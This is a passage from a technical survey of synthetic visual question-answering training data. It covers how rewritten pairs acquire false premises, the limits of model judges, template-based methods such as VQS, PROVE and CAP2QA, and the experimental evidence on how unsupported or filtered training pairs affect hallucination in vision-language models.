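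A judge's rejection rate alone is weak evidence of how many bad pairs remain after filtering. The judge in MAmmoTH-VL rejected 48.4 per cent of chart pairs. If it caught 94 per cent of bad pairs and wrongly rejected 6 per cent of good ones, then about 48 per cent of the chart pairs were bad before filtering and 5.6 per cent of the remaining pairs would be bad. If it caught only 70 per cent of bad pairs, with the same rate of false alarms, then 66 per cent were bad before filtering and 39 per cent of the remaining pairs would be bad.

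A judge is likely to miss many unsupported pairs if the same model rewrote the questions. Many of these pairs exist because the model misread the image, and it may misread it the same way when judging the pair. Suppose half of the unsupported pairs come from such misreadings and half from careless wording. A judge that caught 94 per cent of the careless errors but only 10 per cent of the misreadings would catch 52 per cent overall, even though it would score very well on a test of ordinary mistakes.

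*Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this effect in medical visual question answering. Six models judged their own and each other's wrong answers without knowing which model had written each one. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each error was. For all six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the answer was their own.

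If a judge accepts 30 per cent of other models' wrong answers, the odds of acceptance are 0.3 to 0.7. Multiplying these odds by 2.32 gives an acceptance rate of about 50 per cent, and multiplying them by 8.53 gives about 79 per cent. The detection rate would therefore fall from 70 per cent to about 50 or 21 per cent. With *b* at 10 per cent and *f* at 6 per cent, the share of bad pairs left after filtering would rise from 3.4 per cent to 5.6 or 8.5 per cent. The study concerns wrong medical answers, so the size of the effect may differ for false premises about everyday photographs.

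Heakl and colleagues found a more encouraging result with short claims. Their checker, which had the same weights as the model that described the images, rejected 244 of 247 claims in which they had changed a number or label. But the model had no particular tendency to make these planted errors. On real output, at least two of four other models rejected 26.7 per cent of the diagram arrows that the checker had accepted, 8.3 per cent of the chart values, and none of the claims that an object was present. The other models may sometimes have been wrong, so these figures suggest that the checker misses some errors but don't measure how many.

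Using a model from another company does not guarantee independence either. In the same comparison, agreement depended more on a model's size than on its family, and a small model from a different family was a worse checker. Heakl and colleagues conclude that an independent check needs a larger model.

The most reliable way to find a filter's detection rate is to have people label a random sample of the rewriter's real output before the filter runs, so that the sample includes pairs the filter will accept. The sample must be large. If 10 per cent of pairs are bad, a sample of 500 contains only about 50 bad ones, so a measured detection rate of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

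## Can rewriting be constrained so that the answer stays true?

Rewriting can be constrained to keep the answer true for questions that a program can answer. A developer can have a program write each question and compute its answer, then let a model change only the wording, instead of letting the model rewrite freely and looking for bad pairs afterwards. Heakl and colleagues tested this with a method they call VQS. They checked 437 reworded questions against the programs that produced them, and at least 99 per cent still matched at each of three model sizes. In a separate check, about 6 per cent of the stored answers were wrong because the programs had worked from faulty descriptions of the images.

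### From image to record to question

VQS starts with images that have no questions. A vision-language model turns each image into a structured record whose format depends on the type of image. The record of a photograph lists up to ten objects, with up to three attributes each, and up to twelve relations such as "on" or "holding". The record of a chart lists the printed values, that of a diagram lists the labelled parts and the arrows between them, and that of an infographic lists the labelled figures. The software enforces the format while the model writes, so no field can be missing. This does not guarantee that the contents are true, but the model can leave an illegible number blank.

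A fixed program then fills in a question template from the record and computes the answer from the same fields. Heakl and colleagues wrote 70 families of templates by hand. The simplest require looking up a single value, while others require counting, comparing, subtracting or following a chain of relations. If the record doesn't determine the answer, the program writes no question. For example, one template is for questions about whether the two highest values on a chart add up to more than the three lowest. Its program returns nothing if the chart has fewer than five values or the two sums are equal.

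This rules out most of the faults in the kettle example. The record has no field for prices, so no template can produce a question about the kettle's price. The colour of the lid would have to come from the lid's entry, not the kettle's. A question could mention a mug only if the model had already put a non-existent mug in the record.

### One question from start to finish

One of the questions that Heakl and colleagues trace comes from an infographic with figures for China and the United States:

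1. The model records 1,334 for China and 340 for the U.S.
2. A program fills in the template "How much higher is ⟨a⟩ than ⟨b⟩?" and subtracts one figure from the other, which gives 994.
3. The model rewords the question. Here it only adds "the" before "U.S."
4. In the claim check, the model looks at the image again and reads back both figures. The difference is still 994.
5. In the blind test, the model guesses four times without the image. One guess is 10,000,000, and another is that China is "taller than the U.S. by about 3,000 miles". None of the four is right.

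In the last filter, the model about to be trained answers every question eight times, and a question stays only if the model gets it right at least once but not every time.

The pair about China passed, although the question doesn't specify what is higher. Anyone looking at the infographic can presumably work out what the figures measure, so the image supports the pair. But the wording is poor, and the model was not allowed to add the missing noun, because the rule that keeps a non-existent mug out of a question also keeps out helpful detail.

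### What the model may change

Under the paraphrase prompt, the model must make the question sound natural and keep its meaning exactly the same. It must not answer the question, add or remove any condition, or introduce new words or entities. The model is never given the computed answer. Heakl and colleagues explain that an unconstrained rewrite "silently changes the computation". If "How many red mugs are there?" became "How many mugs are there?", the program's count might no longer be right, and the stored pair would not show why.

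Another guard rejects paraphrases that contain new content words. It rejected a harmless change from "the three highest values" to "the three largest values", though it isn't completely strict, since it let the model change "shown" to "depicted". If the original question didn't mention a mug, "mug" would be a new content word, so the guard directly addresses the most awkward kind of drift.

The claim check and the blind test do not show whether the reworded question still asks for what the program computed, so Heakl and colleagues audited 437 questions from all 70 families. The final wording matched the program in 99.8 per cent of cases with a model of 2 billion parameters, 100 per cent with 4 billion and 99.1 per cent with 8 billion. These figures are the most direct evidence available on how well a restricted rewriter preserves the original meaning, but they measure only whether the question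 changed, not whether the answer was wrong for other reasons.

The percentages correspond to one, zero and four mismatches, so the differences between the models could easily be due to chance. All four of the largest model's errors were in yes-or-no comparisons, where it swapped two years. In an invented example, "Was the value higher in 2018 than in 2020?" would become "Was the value higher in 2020 than in 2018?", while the stored answer stayed "Yes". The guard cannot detect the swap because it adds no words. The difficulty filter might remove some of these questions by accident. A model that read the chart correctly would answer "No" all eight times, and the filter would drop the question because no answer matched the stored one.

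Other developers check the rewording itself. *Perceptual Taxonomy* (2025) also starts from template questions, and keeps a model's paraphrase only if it preserves the attributes, the marked image regions, the question's intent and the uniqueness of the correct answer. In *MInfoVisQA*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) translated questions about charts and tables into 24 languages. A model polished the wording without seeing the answer, and a separate review then compared the two versions on the quantity requested, the things compared, any negation and the time period, so it should catch a pair of swapped years.

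The same model could both edit and review the questions, and Jiang and colleagues did not treat its verdict as proof that two questions were equivalent. Automatic screening passed only 18.2 per cent of the 8,960 versions. People inspected all 8,960 and, after repairs, accepted them all. Many of the automatic flags were false alarms, and the researchers did not count the corrections, so the 81.8 per cent that failed screening is not an error rate.

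### When a model writes the program

Hand-written templates limit the variety of questions, so an obvious next step is to have a model write the program as well. *Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) does this to build a benchmark called PROVE. It uses 5,000 images with detailed human-written descriptions averaging 136 words. A language model had broken each description into about 41 facts about objects, attributes and relations. GPT-4o used the description and these facts to write 10 to 15 question-answer pairs per image, each with a short program that looks up the answer among the facts.

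Running the programs removed 18.3 per cent of the pairs because the program failed, and another 9.8 per cent because its result differed in meaning from the answer that GPT-4o had written. Further filters removed about half of the rest, including duplicates, pairs that a separate model classified as unsupported by the image, and trivial questions. In their preprint, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a trivial question about what material a stadium's "horizontal concrete bar" is made of. Roughly 36 per cent of the original pairs remained, a total of 10,600.

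A program can return the expected answer without testing the whole question. In one printed example, the question is what stands on the platform in front of some fake castle fencing, and the answer is a set of miniature fantasy figures. The program finds the platform and lists everything with a recorded relation to it. The result includes the fencing as well as the figures, but the pair passes because the result only has to be close in meaning to the answer. The program never checks what is on the platform or in front of the fencing. Similarly, a program that looked up the kettle's colour would return "Red" for "What colour is the kettle beside the mug?" without looking for a mug.

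Some questions in PROVE also go beyond what an image can establish. One asks how the scene would change if a vehicle's windows had a dark tint, and the answer is that it might be harder to see inside. This is a sensible guess, but a list of facts cannot confirm it.

Even so, people rated the pairs highly. Three annotators judged each of 170 pairs from 100 images that Prabhu and colleagues had set aside for the purpose. By majority vote, 95.9 per cent of the questions were relevant to the image and 98.2 per cent of the answers were correct. The relevance rate is only partial evidence that the questions lack false premises, because a question can be relevant to an image and still contain a false detail.

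When Heakl and colleagues tested model-written programs on VQS's records, people judged that only 85.3 per cent of the questions matched what their programs computed. Training on these pairs instead of the template pairs lowered the model's average score over ten benchmarks from 62.4 to 61.4.

The two results are compatible. PROVE used a stronger model, human-written descriptions and heavier filtering. The two audits also measured different things, since an answer can be right for the image even if the program did not test the question properly. But the 85.3 per cent shows that a program offers much less protection when the model that writes it also chooses the question than when a person has matched the question to the calculation in advance, as in a hand-written template.

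### How many answers were right

The earlier human check of 500 questions, which compared majority voting with a judge model, also covered the answers VQS computed. It included 125 questions for each type of image. The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Source of the answer | Questions kept (%) | Correct among those kept (%) | Correct pairs | Wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
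| Program with claim check | 76.0 | 94.4 | 359 | 21 |
| Majority vote | 92.0 | 76.4 | 351 | 109 |
| Judge model | 90.8 | 82.2 | 373 | 81 |

The judge model produced slightly more correct pairs than the program, but almost four times as many wrong ones. So VQS gives a cleaner dataset, but not more good pairs. The lost questions matter little to a developer with plenty of unlabelled images. All three methods answered the same template questions, so the comparison does not show how VQS would do against a model that writes its own questions freely.

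Much of the accuracy comes from training the model to write better records, which Heakl and colleagues do without human labels. The model writes four records for each image and checks every claim in each. The best record becomes a training example if it has at least four claims and its share of confirmed claims is at least ten percentage points above the average for the four records. This produced 4,792 examples from 12,000 images.

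In a hand check of 150 samples, this training raised the share of correct answers from 86.8 to 96.1 per cent. When the checker instead accepted or rejected each record as a whole, the share reached 94.0 per cent. Under that scheme, a record with one mistake gets the same verdict as a record with five, so the choice among several rejected records is often arbitrary.

Because the model learns from its own judgments, it might have learned to write records that pass its own checks rather than accurate ones. Heakl and colleagues tested for this by comparing the records with human annotations of photographs, charts and diagrams. The match improved for all three, by 5.0 to 7.4 points on a scale of 100. It improved most for diagrams, but they still had the lowest score, 82.6.

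They also removed parts of the method one at a time and trained the 2-billion-parameter model on the resulting questions.

| Version | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Model before this training | 59.2 |
| Full method | 62.4 |
| Without the difficulty filter | 62.1 |
| Without the enforced record format | 61.9 |
| Without the blind test | 61.8 |
| Without the claim check | 60.9 |
| Without training on better records | 58.0 |

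The claim check mattered more than the blind test, which fits their different purposes. Differences of a few tenths of a point may only be variation between training runs. The most striking result is in the last row, where questions from untrained records left the model worse than it was at the start. Even a program that computes correctly produces a bad question-answer pair if the record is bad, and Heakl and colleagues think the model got worse because 13.2 per cent of the answers to those questions were wrong.

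### What the method gives up

The main drawback is that templates limit the range of questions. They can be used to write questions about the difference between two bars or whether there are chairs to the right of a painting, but not about why a person in a photograph looks worried or how a machine works. The answers are words, numbers or short phrases. This is enough for VQS, which trains a model by rewarding answers that match the stored one, but many developers rewrite old pairs because they want longer answers with explanations.

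Training also helps more when it covers more template families. The smallest model's average rose by 1.9 points with ten families and by 3.18 with all 70, and the gain had not levelled off. But a person has to write a template and a matching program for each new family, and some of the resulting questions are stilted, such as "Which are the 3 highest in HOW AMERICANS RATE BUSINESS FIGURES?"

Another drawback is that the method discarded 24 per cent of the questions in the human evaluation. The claim check rejected some of these, and it is more likely to reject a question about a sum of many values than one about a single bar.

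The most serious weakness is that errors in the record pass into the answer. One question asked for the sum of the three highest values on a chart of spending as a percentage of GDP. The record gave 4.8 for each of 2021, 2022 and 2023, so the program computed 14.4. When the model checked these values, it read them as about 5.4 or 5.5, so the question was discarded.

The record was also incomplete. It stopped at 2023, after 24 values, the most the format allows for one series, but the chart continues to 2030 and reaches 5.9. If the model had read 2021 to 2023 correctly, every claim in the record would have passed, and the sum would still have been wrong because the highest values were missing. The claim check covers the fields that a program reads, so it wouldn't flag a missing field. Counting has the same problem. If a photograph shows three mugs and the record lists two, both of those mugs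 are in the photograph, but the count is wrong.

The checker can also confirm a false entry, especially, as the comparison with other checkers suggested, for diagram arrows and chart values.

### Keeping to what a caption states

A simpler restriction limits a language model to facts a person has already written down. *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* (2024) does this with a method called CAP2QA. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 receives a human-written caption from the COCO collection, but not the image, and turns it into question-answer pairs. The prompt requires that "Any content should be included by the given context." It forbids questions that the caption does not answer, questions that imply their own answers, and extra explanation.

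A filter then removes pairs that reveal how they were made, such as "Is the dessert in the caption meant for one person or two people?" If no pairs are left, the model tries again. The method produced 873,631 pairs about 122,906 images.

Liu and colleagues also worked from COCO captions, but they wanted long descriptions and reasoning, which leave room for guesses. The answers in their data average about 61 words, compared with 5 in CAP2QA's. A five-word answer that repeats part of a caption has little room for invented details such as a backpack or rear wheel.

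The evidence for CAP2QA comes from trained models, not from an audit of the pairs. When a small model trained on CAP2QA's data listed the objects in photographs, 9 per cent of its answers named something that was not there, compared with 76 per cent for the same model trained on the data of Liu and colleagues. Short answers give a model fewer chances to be wrong, which probably explains part of the gap. Answer length can't explain the whole gap, because the model trained on CAP2QA's data also named more of the objects that were present, 32 per cent against 21.

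CAP2QA does not test whether the language model obeyed the prompt. The filter checks for words such as "caption", so a question about an invented mug would pass. A true caption can also lead to an ambiguous question. If the caption mentions a man with a racket and the photograph shows two such men, "What is the man wearing on his head?" has no single answer, and a model without the image cannot detect this.

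The three methods differ in where they get their facts and in how firmly they tie each answer to them:

| Method | Source of facts | Writer of the question | Link between facts and answer | Correct answers in a human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQS (Heakl and colleagues) | A model's record of the image | Hand-written template, then a restricted paraphrase | A fixed program computes the answer | 94.4% |
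| PROVE (Prabhu and colleagues) | Long description by a person | GPT-4o | A model-written program and several filters | 98.2% |
| CAP2QA (*Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation*) | Short caption by a person | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | Instructions in the prompt | No check |

The two percentages come from different images and questions, so they do not show that PROVE's approach is more accurate. PROVE benefited from careful human descriptions, which would be expensive to collect for millions of training images. VQS needs only the images, but it depends on a model to describe them accurately.

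### Changing the picture instead

New pairs can also be made by editing the image and keeping the question the same. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *VICO*, using computer-generated scenes of simple shapes whose contents are fully recorded. If the question is how many red cubes there are and an edit turns one of them blue, rerunning the question's program gives an answer that is lower by one. They discard any edit that makes the question ambiguous, for example by creating a second object that fits a description meant for one.

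Their rule for charts is weaker. If exactly one cell in the chart's data table matches the original answer, they take the new answer from the same row and column after the edit. This works for a question about Canada's figure. But the question might ask for the highest figure on the chart, which is Canada's before the edit. If the edit raises another country above Canada, the rule still returns Canada's figure, which is now wrong. Recalculating the maximum would avoid this, as rerunning the program does for the cubes.

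Ordinary photographs have no complete record of their contents, so Lu and colleagues keep the old question and answer and let an image editor change the picture, but not the objects that the answer depends on. They also reject edits that add another object of a kind the question counts, or that alter a spatial relation it asks about.

One of their examples shows why the protection is needed. The original question asked where a street lamp was in relation to a sculpture, and the answer was "left of". When an image generator was free to change the whole scene, the new answer was "right of", but the new picture had several lamps and several objects that looked like sculptures. Neither answer could be verified, because it was no longer clear which lamp and which sculpture the question referred to.

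## What does training on unsupported pairs do to a model?

In principle, training on unsupported pairs teaches a model to accept what a question assumes and to guess when the image doesn't contain the answer. The evidence supports parts of this account. Models trained on answers with many invented details invent more details themselves, and models trained without examples of objecting to a question almost never object. But researchers have not isolated the effect of training on rewritten questions with false premises, and several recent attempts to filter training data have done little better than deleting examples at random.

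### What fine-tuning rewards

Fine-tuning adjusts a model so that it gives the stored answer a higher probability. For an image *I*, a rewritten question *Q′* and a stored answer made up of *T* tokens (words or parts of words), the usual loss is

−(1/*T*) Σ log *P*(*a*ₜ | *I*, *Q′*, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁)

where *a*ₜ is the token at position *t*. Training lowers this number. As Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026) point out in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, the standard version treats all tokens equally. Nothing in it depends on whether the answer is true.

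Training on an unsupported pair changes a model most when the model would otherwise have answered that the object is missing. Suppose a model is given the image of the worktop with the red kettle and the question "What colour is the kettle beside the mug?", and the stored answer is "Red". The model gives a probability of 80 per cent to "There", the start of "There is no mug", 15 per cent to "Red", and 5 per cent to everything else. The training step raises the model's internal score for "Red" in proportion to 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 and lowers its score for "There" in proportion to 0.80. If the model had already given "Red" a probability of 95 per cent, the increase would be in proportion to only 0.05.

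The other faulty kettle pairs lead to different habits. No photograph shows what a kettle cost, so a model can predict "£40" only from the question's wording and the prices given as answers to similar questions in training. If a third of such questions had the answer "£40", the loss would be lowest when the model gave "£40" a probability of one third, whatever the picture showed. In the black lid pair, the image shows the right answer, but training makes the model less likely to give it.

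Trained models guess from wording. *PostAlign* (2025) took away 500 photographs and checked whether the words that a model had hallucinated still appeared. The overlap was 89.2 per cent. Shen and colleagues replaced each picture with a very noisy version and found that, for most of the objects a model had invented in its descriptions, the probability of the words hardly changed. The same was true of most of the real objects, because a model can often predict those from the surrounding text too. Neither result shows that unsupported training pairs caused the guessing.

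A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same data, except that one would get unsupported pairs and the other would get supported versions of those pairs. Both would then answer questions with false premises. The available experiments instead clean a dataset, add to it or remove parts of it, and most test something other than false premises.

### Adding objections

One early remedy was to add training questions that a model should reject. Liu, Lin and colleagues observed in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (2024, first released in 2023) that most models had been trained only on instructions that fitted the image, and tended to answer "Yes" to anything. Their LRV-Instruction dataset has 400,000 instructions for 35,000 images. About 180,000 of the instructions are negative: they mention something absent from the image, give an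 object in the image the wrong attribute, or change a fact such as a name in a news caption. The answers paired with these instructions point out the error.

GPT-4 wrote the instructions from text descriptions of about 21 regions in each photograph. Ten annotators checked 500 samples and found that 91 per cent of the instructions suited the image and 85 per cent of the answers were acceptable. These figures measure data quality in general, but they also mean that a dataset designed to reduce hallucination had unacceptable answers in about one sample in seven. In one printed example, the question is whether a woman in blue trousers and a pink shirt is sitting on the floor, and the stored answer is that there is no hot air balloon.

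The most useful experiment varied the mix of positive and negative instructions. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No" to each test item.

| Training mix | Correct on positive items (%) | Correct on negative items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | 97 | 5 |
| Two positive to one negative | 95 | 50 |
| Equal numbers | 92 | 85 |
| One positive to two negative | 87 | 86 |
| All negative | 10 | 98 |

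The all-positive data was mostly sound, yet the resulting model rejected almost nothing. So removing every drifted pair from a dataset would not be enough to teach a model to object, because the model also needs examples of objections. Training on the equal mix lowered the score on positive items by 5 points, a much smaller loss than the quarter of valid questions that models rejected after the preference training by Khayatan and colleagues. But the test items came from the same process as the training data, so the model may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4's style of negative question.

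The results are weaker on POPE, the separate test of object recognition. Liu, Lin and colleagues used the training recipe of a model called mPLUG-Owl but replaced the LLaVA data, the visual instruction data from Liu, Li and colleagues. Accuracy rose from 52 to 86 per cent on questions about random absent objects, but only from 60 to 65 per cent on questions about absent objects that often accompany the ones in the picture, such as a mug when the picture shows a kettle.

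### Cleaning the answers

In *HalluciDoctor* (2024), Yu, Li and colleagues cleaned the LLaVA data itself. They first estimated how much of it was wrong, using an object detector and a model that scores how well text matches an image. By this measure, 28.1 per cent of sentences mentioned an absent object, 36.0 per cent contained a wrong relation and 33.7 per cent a wrong attribute. The tools make mistakes, so these rates are rough. The rates also describe the content of the text and do not count questions with false premises.

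The cleaning combines a claim check with an agreement test:

1. A parser splits the text into objects, attributes and relations.
2. ChatGPT writes a question about each one.
3. Three vision-language models answer the question from the image.
4. A scoring model compares their answers with the original text. If the average agreement is below 0.5, the item counts as a hallucination.
5. ChatGPT removes it and smooths the sentence.

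After this, an estimated 8.3 per cent of sentences mentioned an absent object. Yu and colleagues then made extra training images by inserting commonly hallucinated objects, such as clocks, into scenes where they rarely appear, so that a model would rely less on which objects usually appear together.

MiniGPT-4 was trained on each version. The hallucination score in the table averages six measures of invented objects, relations and attributes in the model's descriptions of photographs. MME is a benchmark of 14 yes-or-no tasks.

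| Training data | Hallucination score (%) | MME |
|---|---|---|
| Original MiniGPT-4 | 9.23 | 539 |
| LLaVA data | 21.73 | 1,149 |
| Cleaned LLaVA data | 13.75 | 1,207 |
| Cleaned data plus new images | 12.03 | 1,276 |

The paper's headline result is a 44.6 per cent relative reduction in hallucinations, from 21.73 to 12.03. Cleaning alone reduced them by about 37 per cent, and the new images accounted for the rest of the drop.

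The comparison between the original and cleaned data is the best evidence in this group that bad answers cause harm, because most of the dataset stayed the same. The cleaned answers were about 9 per cent shorter, too small a change to explain much of the result. The comparison with the original MiniGPT-4 is weaker evidence because, in the example Yu and colleagues print, that model writes a much shorter description, which leaves less room for mistakes.

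Yu and colleagues also trained MiniGPT-4 on LRV-Instruction. Averaging the same six measures gives 17.5 per cent, better than with the uncleaned LLaVA data but worse than with the cleaned version. So removing false content worked better for descriptions than adding objections. Yu and colleagues did not test which approach makes a model better at rejecting a false premise.

### Filtering, compared with chance

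A more recent study shows how hard it can be to tell a good filter's effect from chance. In *MM-DataLoop*, Peng, Ju and colleagues (2026) tried 34 versions of a training set on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small vision-language model. The starting material included the LLaVA data, long captions, mathematics problems and charts. They trained the same base model afresh on each version for three passes, then averaged its scores on five benchmarks. The base model scored 57.72.

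They had tried rewriting at around the fifteenth version, and it changed about 87 per cent of the answers. After inspecting the output, they decided to keep the source answers and use a model only to choose which examples to remove. They do not report how many of the changed answers were wrong, and some changes may have been harmless rewording, so 87 per cent is not an error rate. It does show that a model that rewrites answers can leave little of the source labelling intact. The paper gives no separate score for the rewriting, so its effect on the trained model is unknown.

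Version 23 introduced the first filter of the new kind. A verifying model flagged answers as wrong, and the researchers removed those it flagged with a confidence of at least 0.9, which cut 31.0 per cent of the pool used for version 17. The average score rose from 62.04 to 62.46.

Peng, Ju and colleagues then treated image support as separate from correctness. An answer can be correct even if the image doesn't establish it. For example, if the photograph of the kettle came with the question "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" and the answer "100 °C", the pair would pass a check for correct labels but fail a check for image support.

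They split the examples that failed the second check into two groups. One consisted mainly of questions from ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions that often need outside knowledge, and the other held the rest. The table compares three ways of removing these examples with three random deletions, each the same size as the ScienceQA removal.

| Version | Removed from version 23 | Average score | Change |
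|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Apparently both groups | 62.36 | −0.10 |
| 28 | Other flagged examples | 61.90 | −0.56 |
| 29 | 9,967 flagged ScienceQA examples | 62.95 | +0.49 |
| Random deletion 1 | Same number, at random | 62.93 | +0.47 |
| Random deletion 2 | Same number, at random | 62.87 | +0.41 |
| Random deletion 3 | Same number, at random | 62.42 | −0.04 |

The random deletions averaged 62.74, with a standard deviation of 0.276. The best filter scored 0.21 points above that average, less than one standard deviation, and 0.02 points above the best random deletion. More than half of the filter's gain over version 23 also appeared when examples were removed at random. The filter's benefit is therefore not clearly distinguishable from chance.

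The same spread casts doubt on both the earlier gain of 0.42 points, which had no random comparison, and the −0.10. The −0.56 is larger, but it comes from a single run.

Other results from the search are consistent with this. Removing all the ScienceQA questions, instead of only the flagged ones, lowered the score by 1.85 points, so the topic was useful even if some of its examples were not. Across eight versions each, the researchers' guided choices produced the best single result, but two sets of random choices had higher averages (62.35 and 62.24, against 62.13). A later version that changed the resolution of some images had the highest score overall, 63.04.

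Choosing sources mattered more than judging individual examples. The model trained on version 29, which has 141,052 examples, scored 2.85 points higher than the one trained on the full pool of 496,933. Much of that gain came from earlier decisions to drop whole subsets. Data quality may not be the only reason for the difference, because each model made three passes over its data, so the one trained on the full pool also took about three times as many training steps.

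### Ratings that leave out the answer

Wiedmann and colleagues filtered FineVision by its four ratings, two of which cover dependence on the image and correspondence between image and question. They trained a 460-million-parameter model on data above various thresholds and averaged its results on 11 benchmarks. Filtering by any one rating generally did not help, and the full dataset still gave the best result when they combined all four.

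The printed prompts help explain why. Both image-related prompts contain the question but not the stored answer. Another prompt is for comparing the answer with the question, but the model that scores it works only from text, so no rating checks the answer against the picture. The question about the kettle's lid could get full marks for correspondence because the lid is in plain view, and the answer "Red" would stay in the dataset. The mug question might get 4, the score for an image with "most needed elements".

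The ratings also differ by type of material. Chart questions tend to score high on correspondence and low on visual dependence, while captions and general questions do the opposite, so any strict threshold changes the mix of subjects as well as the quality. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude only that their own scores make poor filters, and that other methods might work. Peng, Ju and colleagues also had poor results with a general quality score. It labelled 82.6 per cent of 192,000 mathematics examples as low quality, apparently because the answers were short, and removing the lowest-scoring group reduced the average by 0.64 points.

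Shen and colleagues measured dependence on the image without asking a model for an opinion. For each token in a stored answer, they compared its probability given the real image, *p*, with its probability given a very noisy copy, *p*\*:

*d* = (*p* − *p*\*) / max(*p*, *p*\*)

A token's value is near 1 if the token depends heavily on the picture and near 0 if the picture makes little difference. The researchers added up the values for each sample in the LLaVA data, ranked the samples by their totals, and removed those at one end of the ranking. They trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on the rest and then had it describe photographs.

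| Samples removed | Descriptions with an absent object (%) | Real objects mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 78.7 |
| Random 10% | 52.8 | 78.6 |
| Random 20% | 50.4 | 78.3 |
| Least dependent 10% | 49.2 | 78.3 |
| Least dependent 20% | 46.8 | 78.4 |
| Most dependent 10% | 44.4 | 76.9 |
| Most dependent 20% | 48.4 | 75.2 |

Removing the 10 per cent of samples whose answers depended most on the image helped more than removing those whose answers depended least. It also made the model mention fewer real objects. If bad data mainly taught models to ignore the image, removing the least dependent samples should have helped most. Shen and colleagues think the most dependent samples contain both useful visual detail and invented detail. That is plausible, because the measure detects whether the picture affects an answer, and a picture can strongly suggest something false. For example,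 a picture of a kitchen worktop makes "mug" a more likely answer than a grey blur does, even if there is no mug on the worktop.

Random deletion also helped here, by 4.2 points at 10 per cent and 6.6 at 20 per cent. Each result comes from one training run, so these gains suggest that scores can move by several points for no good reason. Compared with random deletion of the same size, removing the least dependent samples gained about 3.6 points at both 10 and 20 per cent, while removing the most dependent gained 8.4 points at 10 per cent but only 2.0 at 20 per cent.

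Repairing examples, like removing them, may not work. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) used outside vision-language models to check pairs of better and worse answers, repaired better answers that failed, checked the repairs and trained on what was left. None of the resulting models with a valid POPE score beat the untrained model. Dai and colleagues had more success with altered pictures and matching questions. Fine-tuning on as few as 50 images improved LLaVA-1.5's POPE score, and sets of up to 2,000 images gave scores within 0.7 points of one another. So little data seems more likely to change how readily a model answers "Yes" than to improve its ability to perceive what is in an image.

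### When a model labels its own training data

Errors can also feed back into training when a model trains on answers it has produced itself. *VisPlay* starts with two copies of one model. The first writes questions about unlabelled images and the second answers each question several times. The most common answer becomes the label, and its share of the attempts, *c*, serves as a measure of confidence. Before a penalty for repetition, the question writer's reward is

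1 − |2*c* − 1|

This is highest when *c* is one half, so the question writer learns to write questions that split the other copy's answers. The method then keeps only questions with *c* between 0.25 and 0.75. Both steps favour questions for which a majority vote is unreliable.

The answering copy gets a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. Suppose it answers the question about the kettle's lid eight times, with five answers of "Red" and three of "Black", so "Red" becomes the label. The method subtracts the average reward, 0.625, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.48. Each "Red" answer gets a value of +0.77 and each "Black" answer gets −1.29, so the model learns to give the wrong answer, "Red", more often.

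A language model, ChatGLM-Flash, estimated the label accuracies mentioned earlier, which fell from 72 per cent to 65 and then 61. All the figures in that comparison are multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit a sample of 200 questions for each round. If so, the 11-point fall has a margin of error of about 9 points. Heakl and colleagues cite a similar decline, from 79 to 63 per cent, in R-Zero, a related method for text models.

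Even so, the answering model's accuracy on the third and hardest set of questions rose from 36 per cent before training to 45 per cent after three rounds. This can happen because 61 per cent of the labels were still correct, and scattered errors partly cancel out. Errors caused by false premises may cancel out less, because every attempt at a question may accept the same premise, such as a mug that is not in the image.

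The earlier result from Heakl and colleagues shows the clearest link between wrong answers and a weaker model. Training on questions from untrained records left their model below its starting average of 59.2. They also tried two simpler ways of choosing the records, which gave results in the middle of the range.

| How they trained the model that writes the records | Wrong answers (%) | Average after training |
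|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.2 | 58.0 |
| On randomly chosen records | 9.0 | 61.5 |
| On records accepted as a whole | 6.0 | 62.0 |
| On records with the most confirmed claims | 3.9 | 62.4 |

Scores rose with each drop in the error rate, but most of the improvement came between the first two rows, where the rate fell by only about four points. The error rates come from only 150 samples, so the true gap between those rows could be much larger or smaller. The better records may also have led to more useful questions. Like the other label checks, these error rates count wrong answers without separating out changed premises.

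Oddly, one model got worse after training on answers that were 13 per cent wrong, while another apparently got much better with about 39 per cent wrong. This may be partly because the models had different amounts of room to improve. *VisPlay* reported large gains on the older Qwen2.5-VL, but when Heakl and colleagues ran its method on three sizes of the newer Qwen3-VL, the average scores changed by only +0.26, −0.23 and +0.21 points.

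### Why average scores can miss the harm

Most benchmarks contain few questions that a model should reject. In the experiment with different training mixes, the model trained only on positive instructions scored 97 per cent on positive items, and the one trained on an equal mix scored 92. A benchmark made up of valid questions would rank the first model higher, even though it caught only 5 per cent of the faulty questions.

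Including a few questions with false premises in a benchmark would hardly change this. If they made up 1 per cent of the questions, and a model's rate of rejecting them fell from 60 to 20 per cent, its overall score would drop by 0.4 points. A small improvement on the other questions would hide that drop, which is about the size of the gain Peng, Ju and colleagues reported after removing 31 per cent of their data.

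Rewritten and generated data often improves performance elsewhere, because it covers more tasks and gives examples of how to set out an answer. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, training on the LLaVA data doubled MiniGPT-4's MME score and more than doubled its hallucination score. The unfiltered rewrites in *MMEvol* raised the average score but lowered the POPE score. But in MAmmoTH-VL, Guo and colleagues found that training on unfiltered rewrites lowered the average, though badly formatted answers may have been the cause.

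*VisPlay* reports that the average score of MiMo-VL-7B, one of its three models, rose from 43.6 to 45.7 over three rounds, while the model's score on HallusionBench, the only benchmark in the set devoted to hallucination, fell from 87.2 to 74.6. The simple mean of the seven listed scores fell by about one point, so the reported average must use some other calculation.

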